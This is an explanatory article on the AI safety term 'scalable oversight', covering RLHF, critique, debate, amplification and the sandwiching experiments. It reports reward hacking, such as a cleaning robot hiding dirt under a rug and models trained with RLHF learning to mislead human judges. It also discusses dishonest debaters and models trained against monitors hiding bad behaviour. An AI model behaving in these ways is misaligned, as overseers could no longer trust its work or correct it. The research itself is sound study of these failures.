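# What "scalable oversight" means: competing definitions and related terms

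## The problem of judging work that is hard to check

"Scalable oversight" is a term from AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. It refers both to the problem of how people can supervise an AI system when they cannot easily judge its work and to the methods researchers have proposed to deal with that problem. Dario Amodei and colleagues introduced the term in 2016, and research groups have since defined it in ways that do not fully agree. Their disagreements are easier to follow with some knowledge of how developers train AI systems on human judgments and how that training goes wrong.

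### Training from human feedback

A computer can check the results of a few tasks by itself, such as whether a program has won a game of Go. Most useful tasks have no such check, so developers rely on people's judgments. The usual technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train programs to play video games and control simulated robots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, after training the model to imitate answers written by contractors.

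1. People compare outputs. In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds on average. For the language model, contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt.
2. Developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. This is a second model that gives every output a score, r, and predicts from the scores which output a person would prefer. In the 2017 version, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.
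3. Developers train the AI system by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model saves a great deal of human work. In the 2017 experiments, contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest. People also don't need to be able to do the task themselves. They could train a simulated robot to do a backflip because they could recognize a good one. Language models also improved greatly. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

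The training signal, meaning the labels, rewards or comparisons used to change the model, records which outputs people preferred rather than whether those outputs were correct. On harder tasks, people sometimes prefer incorrect outputs.

### A 5,000-line change and one hour to review it

Suppose an AI system submits a 5,000-line change to a large program, and a reviewer has one hour to approve or reject it, which is less than a second per line. The reviewer reads the description, looks through a few files, sees that the tests pass, and approves the change. One of the other files contains a flaw that exposes customer data under rare conditions.

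If developers use this verdict for training, the flawed change is labelled as good in the data. A reward model that fits many such verdicts will give high scores to whatever tends to win approval, such as a confident description and tidy code. The third step of training then pushes the AI system to produce more work with those features, whether or not the code works. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, trace it partly to human judgments, which are least reliable on complex tasks, and partly to reward models that capture people's aims incompletely. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give an example from Atari games. When researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it, the predicted score kept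 rising while the real game score collapsed.

Something similar happens with human judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training on an imperfect reward with training on ground truth, the correct answers that an experimenter holds. For programming tasks, ground truth meant passing every test in a benchmark. Training on ground truth made the answers more correct but raised human approval only slightly, or lowered it. Training on the imperfect reward raised approval much more, but it also made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

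The reviewer could have made this mistake from lack of time or lack of understanding. If time was the problem, the same person would have found the flaw with a free week. But if the flaw depends on the behaviour of an encryption library that the reviewer has never used, reading every line may not reveal it. Hiring ten more reviewers with the same training helps when time is short but does little when they all lack the same knowledge. The distinction isn't sharp, since someone with enough weeks could learn the library.

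Reviewers are already short of time in ordinary software work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output of code changes with AI. The number of changes roughly tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median AI-written change at this company was 66 lines, so a change of 5,000 lines is an extreme case. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though that measure can miss slower damage. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes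 on the public code-hosting site GitHub receive no review.

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers planted bugs in code from ChatGPT and paid experienced contractors to review it. The contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example and still missed many of the bugs. The researchers attributed the missed bugs mostly to short reviews, then to missing knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs.

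It is unsettled which shortage will matter more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that sheer volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. The paper says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The figures from He and colleagues are consistent with the claim about volume, but they cannot show when experts will no longer understand AI-written code, so the "long before" remains a forecast.

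### Four ways to help the reviewer

One response is to use supervision-strengthening methods, which improve the judgments of the overseer (the person, model or combination of the two that judges the work). Four such methods recur throughout the literature. They share the assumption, which Leike and colleagues make explicit, that judging a result is usually easier than producing it.

In **critique**, developers train a model to point out specific faults in an output. The reviewer checks the model's comments before giving a verdict, and so spends the hour on a dozen suspicious passages instead of 5,000 lines. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reported that people with this help found about 50% more flaws in summaries of texts. McAleese and colleagues' critic models caught more of the planted bugs than the paid reviewers did, but also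 reported bugs that did not exist.

Debate is a zero-sum game proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks the winner. In the code review, one system argues that the change is safe, and its opponent names the function that exposes the data. The first replies that an earlier check blocks this, and the opponent produces an input that passes the check. The judge has to follow only this one line of argument. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains that debate could fail if a dishonest system builds a long argument with a single false step that neither side can locate.

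The best-known version of **task decomposition** is iterated amplification, from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current AI system answer those, and the person combines the answers. For example, "Is this change safe?" might become "Which functions touch customer data?" and "Who can call them?" Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly, and the improved system supplies the copies for the next round. The 2018 experiments used five toy puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the person, so they did not test whether people can split up real tasks this way.

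In **recursive reward modelling**, as Leike and colleagues describe it, developers first use ordinary human feedback to train an assistant on a job narrow enough for people to judge, such as summarising what one function does. The assistant then helps a person judge the work of a more capable system. A reward model learns from those assisted judgments, and developers use it to train the more capable system, which can then help judge the next one. This is a form of iterated amplification, but the person and the assistant together supply a judgment of the new system's work, whereas the 2018 puzzles used an answer to copy. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors grow from one round to the next. They also warn about gaps in what the assistants check. If the assistants check speed and style but nobody checks for data leaks, training may make leaks more or less likely.

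There is little evidence on how these methods compare. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews debate, recursive reward modelling and a method that scores each step of a model's reasoning, and concludes that it is too early to rank them for AI agents in production.

### What a model does on cases nobody labelled

Even a perfect reviewer sees only a small part of what an AI system does. Generalization is how a model behaves in the cases nobody labelled, and ordinary RLHF already depends on it. In the final stage of training their language model, Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so every reward came from the reward model's predictions. The finished model could also summarise code and answer questions about it, and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although such examples were very rare in the training data.

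Suppose the reviewer skips the 5,000-line change and spends the hour checking several 50-line changes thoroughly. Developers then train the AI system on those verdicts. On long changes, the system might go on writing correct code, or it might write code that merely looks correct to this reviewer, because both habits would have earned approval on the short changes. The verdicts don't distinguish the two habits unless they cover at least one change that looks correct but isn't.

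A generalization-based method tries to make a model learn the intended behaviour from flawed or partial judgments. In 2023 OpenAI researchers tested whether a strong model could learn from a weaker model's labels and outperform it, a result they called weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers disagree about whether such a method is a kind of oversight, because it doesn't give the reviewer any more time or knowledge.

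### One name for a problem and for its remedies

Saunders and colleagues use "scalable oversight" for the problem of giving models useful feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, call scalable oversight a "field" and their critic a "scalable oversight method". In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe scalable oversight as a research field that develops techniques for supervising models whose abilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's.

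What a sentence claims can depend on whether "scalable oversight" means a problem or the methods for addressing it. Bodkin and colleagues define it as a problem, using the wording of earlier papers, but then make a claim about methods when they write that no one has documented a frontier lab using "such scalable oversight protocols" in production. Those labs clearly have the problem, since the same paper quotes an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. A method can also succeed in an experiment without solving the problem, as when a critic finds 50% more flaws but still misses the one that exposes the data.

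### Four questions for any definition

Oversight can be limited by the reviewer's time or by the reviewer's understanding, and some recent texts name both. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* mentions agents that act faster than a person can review and agents that work outside the reviewer's expertise. *LLM Wardens* (2026) mentions the volume of output and the complexity of the task. Defining the problem only as a lack of time makes quicker or better-chosen reviews look like a solution. But a definition that mentions only understanding leaves out a reviewer who could judge every change but has 300 of them waiting.

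The reviewer's verdict can be used as a training signal, or to evaluate a model or its actions without training on the result. A wrong approval in evaluation lets one flawed change through, but in training it also teaches the system that such changes are acceptable. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to keep some monitoring out of training, because training against a monitor could teach a system to hide bad behaviour.

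Whether scalable oversight includes generalization-based methods depends on the definition. Training a model on the 50-line changes and hoping it generalizes to the long ones counts if oversight means getting good behaviour out of limited supervision, but not if it means producing better judgments.

Success could mean that the reviewer's verdicts match ground truth, or that the trained system writes safe code whatever the reviewer thinks of it. Accurate verdicts may not be enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a procedure can lead the overseer to the right verdict while the AI systems choose which true facts the overseer sees and how to frame them. The reviewer could then be right to approve the change but have a biased impression of what it does.

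## The 2016 definition: too few evaluations to go round

"Scalable oversight" began as one item in a list of ways AI systems might cause accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five research problems and sorted them by where the design process goes wrong. A designer may give a system the wrong objective, or the system may do harm while it is still learning or when it meets conditions unlike its training. The scalable oversight problem arises when the designer has the right objective, or at least a way of checking it, such as asking a person about each case, but checking takes too many resources to do often. The system then has to extrapolate from a few checks and may do so badly. The paper's abstract uses a different name for the same problem, "scalable supervision".

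### A robot that cleans offices

The running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Ideally, developers would reward it according to how happy the user would be after spending a few hours examining the result. That would take too long for every training example, so developers rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether the floor has visible dirt. These signals miss problems that a long inspection would catch, such as dirt the robot has swept under the rug.

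Lost property raises the same difficulty. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside mobile phones, which probably belong to someone. It could find out whether an object is lost property by asking people, but it can't ask them about every object it picks up.

In both cases a competent judge exists. The user would find the dirt under the rug if they looked, and the owner of the phone knows whose it is. The constraint is what Amodei and colleagues call a "limited oversight budget". Their definition covers the reviewer of the 5,000-line code change who would find the flaw given a free week, but not the reviewer who has never used the encryption library.

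"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focuses on how limited human evaluation affects the training signal, but it also raises the problem when discussing safe exploration. A person might approve risky actions before an agent (a system that takes actions) carries them out, but the agent may try too many actions for this to be practical, or take them too fast for people to judge.

### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

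To study the problem, Amodei and colleagues suggested a formal model called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent makes repeated attempts at a task, called episodes, and receives numerical rewards that it learns to increase. In the semi-supervised version, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of the episodes, or of the steps within them, but researchers score it on the total reward from all of them. A robot that cleaned properly only when it expected an inspection would therefore score badly.

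There are two main variants. In the random variant, S is a random set of episodes. In the active variant, the agent requests the rewards it would learn most from, and researchers track both the number of requests and the total training time. For example, a cleaning robot might request an inspection after trying a new method but not after repeating a familiar one.

The baseline is to throw away the unlabelled episodes and apply an ordinary algorithm to the rest. This is slow because, if one episode in ten has a visible reward, the agent needs ten times as many episodes to collect the same number of rewards. The challenge is to learn something from the other nine. One approach is to train a model to predict the missing rewards and give less weight to its less certain predictions. The agent can also use unlabelled episodes to learn how the world responds to actions. For example, a robot can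 learn that a wet mop leaves a carpet damp even if nobody scores the episode.

Much of the work is finding proxies, which are easy-to-obtain signals that predict the true reward, and learning when those predictions hold. The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection well, and later that checking for visible dirt is easier and still useful.

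This example uses invented numbers to show how a rare true reward and a frequent proxy can work together. Suppose the robot cleans an office 1,000 times and a full inspection takes three hours. Inspecting every session would take 3,000 hours, but the user has only 300, so they inspect 100 sessions at random and score each from 0 to 10. A camera checks every session for visible dirt, and a log records whether the robot lifted the rug.

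| Camera and log | Inspected sessions | Average inspection score | Uninspected sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible dirt, rug left alone | 40 | 9 | 360 |
| Visible dirt | 30 | 4 | 270 |
| No visible dirt, rug lifted | 30 | 1 | 270 |

If developers reward the robot whenever the camera finds no dirt, hiding dirt earns as much as removing it. Using the inspections to adjust the value of a clean camera image doesn't fix this. The 70 inspected sessions with no visible dirt average (40 × 9 + 30 × 1) / 70, or about 5.6, so a hidden mess would still earn more than the 4 for a visible one. The proxy becomes useful when developers also take the rug into account in predicting scores. They can then fill in scores of 9, 4 and 1 for the 900 uninspected sessions, and train on 1,000 scores after inspecting only 100 sessions.

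These estimates depend on which sessions are inspected. Suppose that in ten of the 1,000 sessions the robot pushed dirt behind a bookcase and left the rug alone. A random sample of 100 would miss all ten about 35% of the time. When it did, the predicted score for those sessions would be 9, and further training would teach the robot to hide dirt behind the bookcase more often.

Amodei and colleagues hoped that a reliable true reward, even a rare one, might encourage an agent to be open about its work. The agent learns faster when easily obtained signals predict its eventual score, and hiding a mess under the rug stops them from predicting it. They also proposed toy versions of the problem in Atari games, where an agent sees few true rewards but can read the score on the screen. In a harder version, the agent could change the displayed score without changing the real one.

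### Noisy hints and delegated rewards

Distant supervision was another of the 2016 paper's three routes, alongside semi-supervised learning. In distant supervision, people supply facts about a system's decisions in aggregate, or noisy hints about the correct evaluations, instead of evaluating individual decisions. In work on language, for example, a user might tell a system that each sentence contains at least one noun on average. Users of the DeepDive system write rules that each generate many weak labels. Amodei and colleagues thought distant supervision could complement semi-supervised learning, but noted that it would need adapting for agents, whose feedback is more interactive and whose training examples may not be independent.

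In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent takes a small number of long, abstract actions, such as "clean the kitchen", and gets rewards over similarly long periods. It delegates each action to sub-agents, which may delegate further, and gives them artificial rewards for completing it. The sub-agents get frequent feedback even when the top-level reward is rare. But they may do things that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals, and the researchers compare this to people's worry about the top-level agent.

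None of these methods helps the user judge better whether an office is clean, and the list does not include critique or debate. Reward prediction and distant supervision both accept partial or noisy information and rely on the system to learn the intended behaviour from it, so the 2016 definition covers generalization-based methods, which make up most of the list. Hierarchical learning looks a little like the task decomposition in iterated amplification, but it divides up the cleaning, and the user still has to judge the result unaided.

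### Reward on one episode in ten

Amodei and colleagues proposed starting with a deliberately easy experiment. Researchers would train an agent on a basic control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, show it the reward on a random 10% of episodes, and check whether it learned nearly as quickly as an agent that saw every reward. Success seemed "quite likely" because the rewards in such tasks are so simple. The next step would be Atari games, with the agent choosing which rewards to see, followed by tasks with much more complex rewards, perhaps supplied directly by a person.

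The standard of success is learning "almost as quickly and robustly as if all episodes had been labeled". It applies to the formal model, which the researchers considered a possible "strong first step" towards scalable oversight. The standard also assumes that the labels are correct. If the user's three-hour inspections never included the space behind the bookcase, a robot that hid dirt there could still meet the standard by matching a robot trained with every episode labelled.

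Researchers came close to this standard within a year. In their 2017 experiments on learning from human preferences, Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward from their agents and asked people to compare short clips. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The experiments used a version of active learning in which three reward models predicted which clip a person would prefer, and people compared the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

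The timing of feedback also mattered. When the researchers collected all the feedback at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. As in the bookcase example, feedback collected early can't cover behaviour that the agent has not yet discovered.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that further reductions in human feedback were already bringing diminishing returns. Later work extended the approach to agents that learn from stored data. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), at DeepMind, combined a limited number of human reward annotations with unlabelled recordings from a simulated robot arm. Their agents performed nearly as well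 as agents trained with true rewards.

An ordinary person can see what went well in these tasks. One exception was the Atari game Q*bert. With real human feedback, the agent never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to evaluate.

### From cost to comprehension

Amodei and Paul Christiano worked on the 2016 paper, the 2017 experiments, and the 2018 papers on debate and amplification. The 2016 paper used the term "scalable oversight", but the 2017 paper refers only to the "cost of human oversight", and neither 2018 paper uses the term in its argument. The problem being studied also changed over these years.

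In the debate paper, Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling an image, and can only judge others, such as the simulated robot's backflip. Debate is for a third, harder group, where a person can't tell whether an answer is right even with an explanation, because any flaw is too subtle. They mention the human time required only in a list of practical complications, and they propose training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, as in the 2017 experiments.

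Their one experiment also limited what the judge could see, not how long it could look. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed and took turns revealing pixels to a third program, the judge. The judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels, and 88.9% from six that the debaters chose. More time would not have helped, because the rest of the image stayed hidden.

In the amplification paper, Christiano and colleagues write of tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither do such work nor take in enough information to judge it. The time evaluation takes is still part of the problem, since they allow that people might judge an economic policy after watching growth for several years, which is too slow for training. Their measure of success is also close to the one from 2016.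 They count their experiments as a success because the system learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split up the questions, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

The reward-modelling paper is the clearest evidence of what the term meant in 2018, because Leike and colleagues discuss both scarce feedback and results that are hard to evaluate, but apply the term only to the first problem. They explain scalable oversight once, in a review of related work, as the problem of training an agent "with sparse human feedback", and call it narrower than the alignment problem they want to solve. Their own list of challenges includes the amount of feedback. They also describe results that users can't evaluate unaided, such as machine code, a folded protein, or a new gene whose effects on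 an ecosystem take time to appear. They propose recursive reward modelling for this second problem but don't call it scalable oversight. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, from 2026, classes debate and recursive reward modelling as scalable oversight.

The two difficulties are not always easy to separate. Leike and colleagues also imagine training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Judging the novel takes a long time because someone has to read all of it, but most educated readers could do it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 paper on language models, describes tasks whose outputs people can't easily evaluate as a particular interest for future research.

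Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) apply the term to the newer problem in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a guide to accident risk that reviews the five problems from 2016. Under "scalable oversight", they write that AI systems can act too fast for people to monitor or in ways too complex to understand. They accept semi-supervised learning as a first step. But for artificial general intelligence, which would match people across a wide range of tasks, they write that the concern becomes safety instead of "data efficiency or human effort". They expect that people eventually won't be able to tell whether such a system is acting in their interest or deceiving them.

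The contrast with safety is a little unfair to the 2016 paper, which treated scarce evaluations as a safety problem from the start. Williams and Yampolskiy offer no experiment or formal model, so their passage is better evidence of changing usage than of how oversight will fail. Their wording does show how much the meaning had changed. The ideal in 2016 was a user who had spent a few hours examining the result, whereas theirs is written from the AI system's point of view: "If the designers understood what I was doing, they would approve of it."

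In 2022, Anthropic researchers redefined the term in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* to mean supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contradicts the assumption in the 2016 paper's cleaning robot example that people can judge the work well if they have enough time and information. It says people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. Ji and colleagues (2023) credit the term to the 2016 paper, but they add the complexity of what AI systems do to the original problem, the high cost of frequent evaluation. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the amplification paper, has since returned to an account based on cost.

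## Anthropic's 2022 definition: supervising systems that outperform us

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Samuel Bowman and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes an overseer who lacks ability, whereas the overseer in the 2016 paper lacked time. It cites the 2016 paper for its definition but does not mention the change. Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah worked on both papers.

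### A problem, an ability and a set of techniques

The 2022 abstract defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems which "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". The introduction defines it as the ability to give models reliable labels, reward signals or critiques that will "remain effective past the point" at which models reach broadly human-level performance. Neither definition mentions cost.

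The abstract compares a system with its supervisors on one task, so the problem already arises when someone who knows no contract law uses a model that is good at it. The introduction also requires supervision to keep working as models become more capable. Suppose people can catch a model's errors by asking the same question twice and looking for contradictions. That helps with the problem the abstract describes, but it doesn't meet the introduction's requirement if a stronger model would give the same wrong answer both times. Bowman and colleagues also have in mind models that mislead people on purpose, and they expect that supervising such models will mean getting trustworthy information out of untrustworthy sources.

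Later, the paper describes scalable oversight more broadly, as any technique that lets people "reliably use or train" a model that is more capable than they are in important ways but not reliably aligned. Such a model may not apply its abilities to the goals people choose. The technique doesn't have to involve training, so someone who questions a chatbot until they have good reason to trust its answer is doing scalable oversight, even if no developer trains a model on the result.

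The techniques the paper lists are ordinary conversation with a model, debate, market-making (a variant of debate in which a single AI system produces whatever arguments will most change a judge's mind), and a family that combines critique, amplification and recursive reward modelling. All of these aim to improve the overseer's judgments. The phrase "use or train" would also cover a method that relied on generalization to get good behaviour from poor labels, but the introduction's requirement that supervision be reliable would exclude it. The paper discusses no such method, so the two wordings never conflict there.

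Unlike the 2016 definition, the 2022 definition covers the code reviewer who has never used the encryption library. Whether it covers the reviewer who only needs a free week depends on whether working quickly counts as a skill, which is unclear from the paper. Bodkin and colleagues, who compared the two definitions in 2026, say they know of no research on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

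### Sandwiching

In 2022 no AI system broadly exceeded human abilities, so researchers could not test oversight on the systems that worried them. Bowman and colleagues took their solution from Ajeya Cotra's 2021 blog post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Cotra had noted that the language model GPT-3 had absorbed enough medical text to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but imitated those strangers by default. She proposed to "sandwich" the model between people less capable than it and people more capable, and to find ways for the less capable group to reproduce the more capable group's judgments.

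For example, researchers could first train a coding model on feedback from expert software engineers, then try to match its performance using only people who can't code. Cotra guessed that those people would need some mixture of better training, AI assistants, tasks broken into parts, and simpler explanations from the model.

Bowman and colleagues turned this into an experimental design with three roles:

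- **The non-experts** understand the task and try in good faith to supervise the model, but they lack some crucial skill or knowledge.
- **The model** has most of the skills and knowledge that the task requires, but does not reliably use them as people want.
- **The experts** can judge the work properly. They take no part until the end, when they check how well the non-experts did.

The design has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying to align the model until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then compare the result with a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again. They finish when they can say whether any method of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often these methods fail and how much harm the failures would do.

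The aim is a method that lets people get the inner loop right on the first attempt, without expert feedback, on many tasks and with increasingly capable models. If a system outperformed every expert, there would be no outer loop in which experts could catch a mistake. To meet this standard, non-experts must both produce accurate labels and be able to tell when their method has become reliable.

The ban on expert help is essential. One commenter on Cotra's post worried that the health problem would be too easy because developers could train GPT-3 on expert medical advice. That might produce a useful model, but researchers would learn nothing from it about supervising a system when no expert advice exists. In the comments, Cotra endorsed keeping experts "completely and totally absent from the training process".

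Another commenter doubted that experiments alone could solve the problem. The commenter gave the example of a business owner who knows no law writing a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. People have faced that situation for centuries, the commenter argued, yet an owner who is also a legal expert would still usually end up with a better contract. Cotra had already granted that sandwiching might be hard without conceptual progress, but thought that attempting it could produce such progress.

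Bowman and colleagues left out one of Cotra's requirements. Cotra wanted researchers to show that the human work wouldn't grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each piece of work took 10 or 100 times longer to evaluate. This requirement would have kept the 2016 concern with how much human work oversight takes. Under the 2022 test, a method could pass even if it needed a month of questioning for every answer.

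### Ten people and an unreliable chatbot

Bowman and colleagues then ran a small experiment to show that sandwiching was practical. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chatbot that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. Participants could question it however they liked before answering four-option multiple-choice questions.

Some of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in school, university and professional subjects. The others came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test based on stories of about 5,000 words. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the chatbot, which had the whole text.

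Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the chatbot and a different 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person from each task who beat the model's best result without the chatbot and so could not serve as a non-expert. The person excluded from MMLU scored 84% alone, against an average of 57% for the other four, and the person excluded from QuALITY scored 89%, against 49%.

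| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, group vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with model, group vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Human experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, the average person with the chatbot scored about 10 points higher than the model with the best prompting method, and about 18 points higher than the model when asked directly. The largest gain in the paper was 36 points, between group votes by people without and with the chatbot on QuALITY. These votes gave more weight to confident participants. The average individual gained 28 points on that task and 18 on MMLU.

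Participants learned to trust the chatbot's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On MMLU, some turned each answer option into a separate true-or-false question, restarted the conversation for each one, and looked for inconsistencies. On QuALITY, they asked the chatbot for quotations and searched the story for them.

The participants were worse at judging when they were right. The group vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. On QuALITY, it reached 99% on 89 questions, and 88% of those answers were correct. Since the goal of sandwiching is justified confidence, these figures count against the method as much as the accuracy scores count in its favour. Bowman and colleagues say that participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims, and that the results are too weak to support using the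 method where the stakes are high.

### What the shortcuts cost

The experiment relaxed Cotra's design in two ways. One was to keep the model static, so that participants could talk to it but not train it. Bowman and colleagues argue that success under this restriction is nearly as informative as success without it, because developers could later train the model on the answers participants obtained. That seems likely if the answers are accurate. But training can also amplify errors in the answers, and the experiment couldn't detect this because it tested only the "use" part of "use or train".

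The other relaxation was to replace the experts with an answer key. This made scoring easier but restricted the experiment to questions with one clear answer. It also meant that nobody measured how well the model could have done under expert supervision, a comparison the full design calls for.

Another departure weakened the first-attempt test more. After each question, the software showed participants the correct answer so they could learn which strategies worked. This feedback probably didn't inflate the scores much, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. But it meant that participants never had to judge without outside help whether a strategy was reliable enough to use. Bowman and colleagues list this as a limitation and planned to let people practise on a different task in later work.

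The QuALITY task also makes it harder to distinguish the 2016 and 2022 definitions. Its questions are meant for any college-educated English speaker, and participants did badly because they had only five minutes. A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested limiting people's time as an easy way to produce non-experts. This is reasonable in an experiment, but it means the paper's largest gain came on a task that participants could have done themselves with more time.

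### Who supplied the knowledge?

A person and a model can outscore either one alone without the person judging the model's answers. In an invented example, a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of about 55. The model gets 65% right, both overall and on the 60 questions the person doesn't know. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the rest, they score 40 + 39 = 79. That is 14 points more than the model alone, but the advantage will vanish once models know everything the person knows.

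Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed Anthropic's data and found signs of this strategy. On MMLU, participants who answered correctly had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This fits people answering when they knew and quickly deferring when they didn't, but harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference.

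Recchia and colleagues ran their own experiments on subjects in which participants would have little to contribute: contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions after talking to an OpenAI model. The researchers picked questions so that the model was right on three of every four, and taught participants the strategies that had seemed to help in Anthropic's experiment. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's first answer.

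Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation, much like a one-round debate. Reading the arguments made no significant difference overall, but in an exploratory analysis, those who had read them did better on the questions that the model got wrong, which are the ones where oversight matters.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked on 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. That half scored 73% and the other half scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

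Doing research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong and even when the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each correct response. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They say people who expected GPT-4 to be right took support for any of its claims as support for its conclusion. Ten other people who never saw GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers. However, a group of ten is too small to show that seeing GPT-4's answers did harm.

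These results fit the 2022 definition better than the original experiment did, because the model outperformed its supervisors on almost every relevant skill. They don't refute the 2022 paper, which never claimed that conversation would be enough to supervise more capable systems. They are also weak evidence about stronger methods, since the subject experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's checking questions were likely to help. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than judges who saw only a modern frontier model's answer and argument.

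### Asking non-experts what they want

People may not be able to say what they want, a difficulty that the contract example raised but multiple-choice questions leave out. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a sandwiching experiment around this difficulty in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. A non-expert has an idea for a website, and a model writes the requirements document that programmers would work from. Instead of holding an open conversation, the system breaks the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options. The user can also reply that they don't care or don't know. The system updates the remaining questions after each set of answers.

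The researchers wrote up 37 real websites as requirements documents and treated each document as what a user secretly wanted. The score was the share of those requirements that appeared in the model's document. With GPT-5, the score rose from 0.503 after an ordinary conversation to 0.670 with the decision tree, compared with 0.565 to 0.618 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.359 to 0.554 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

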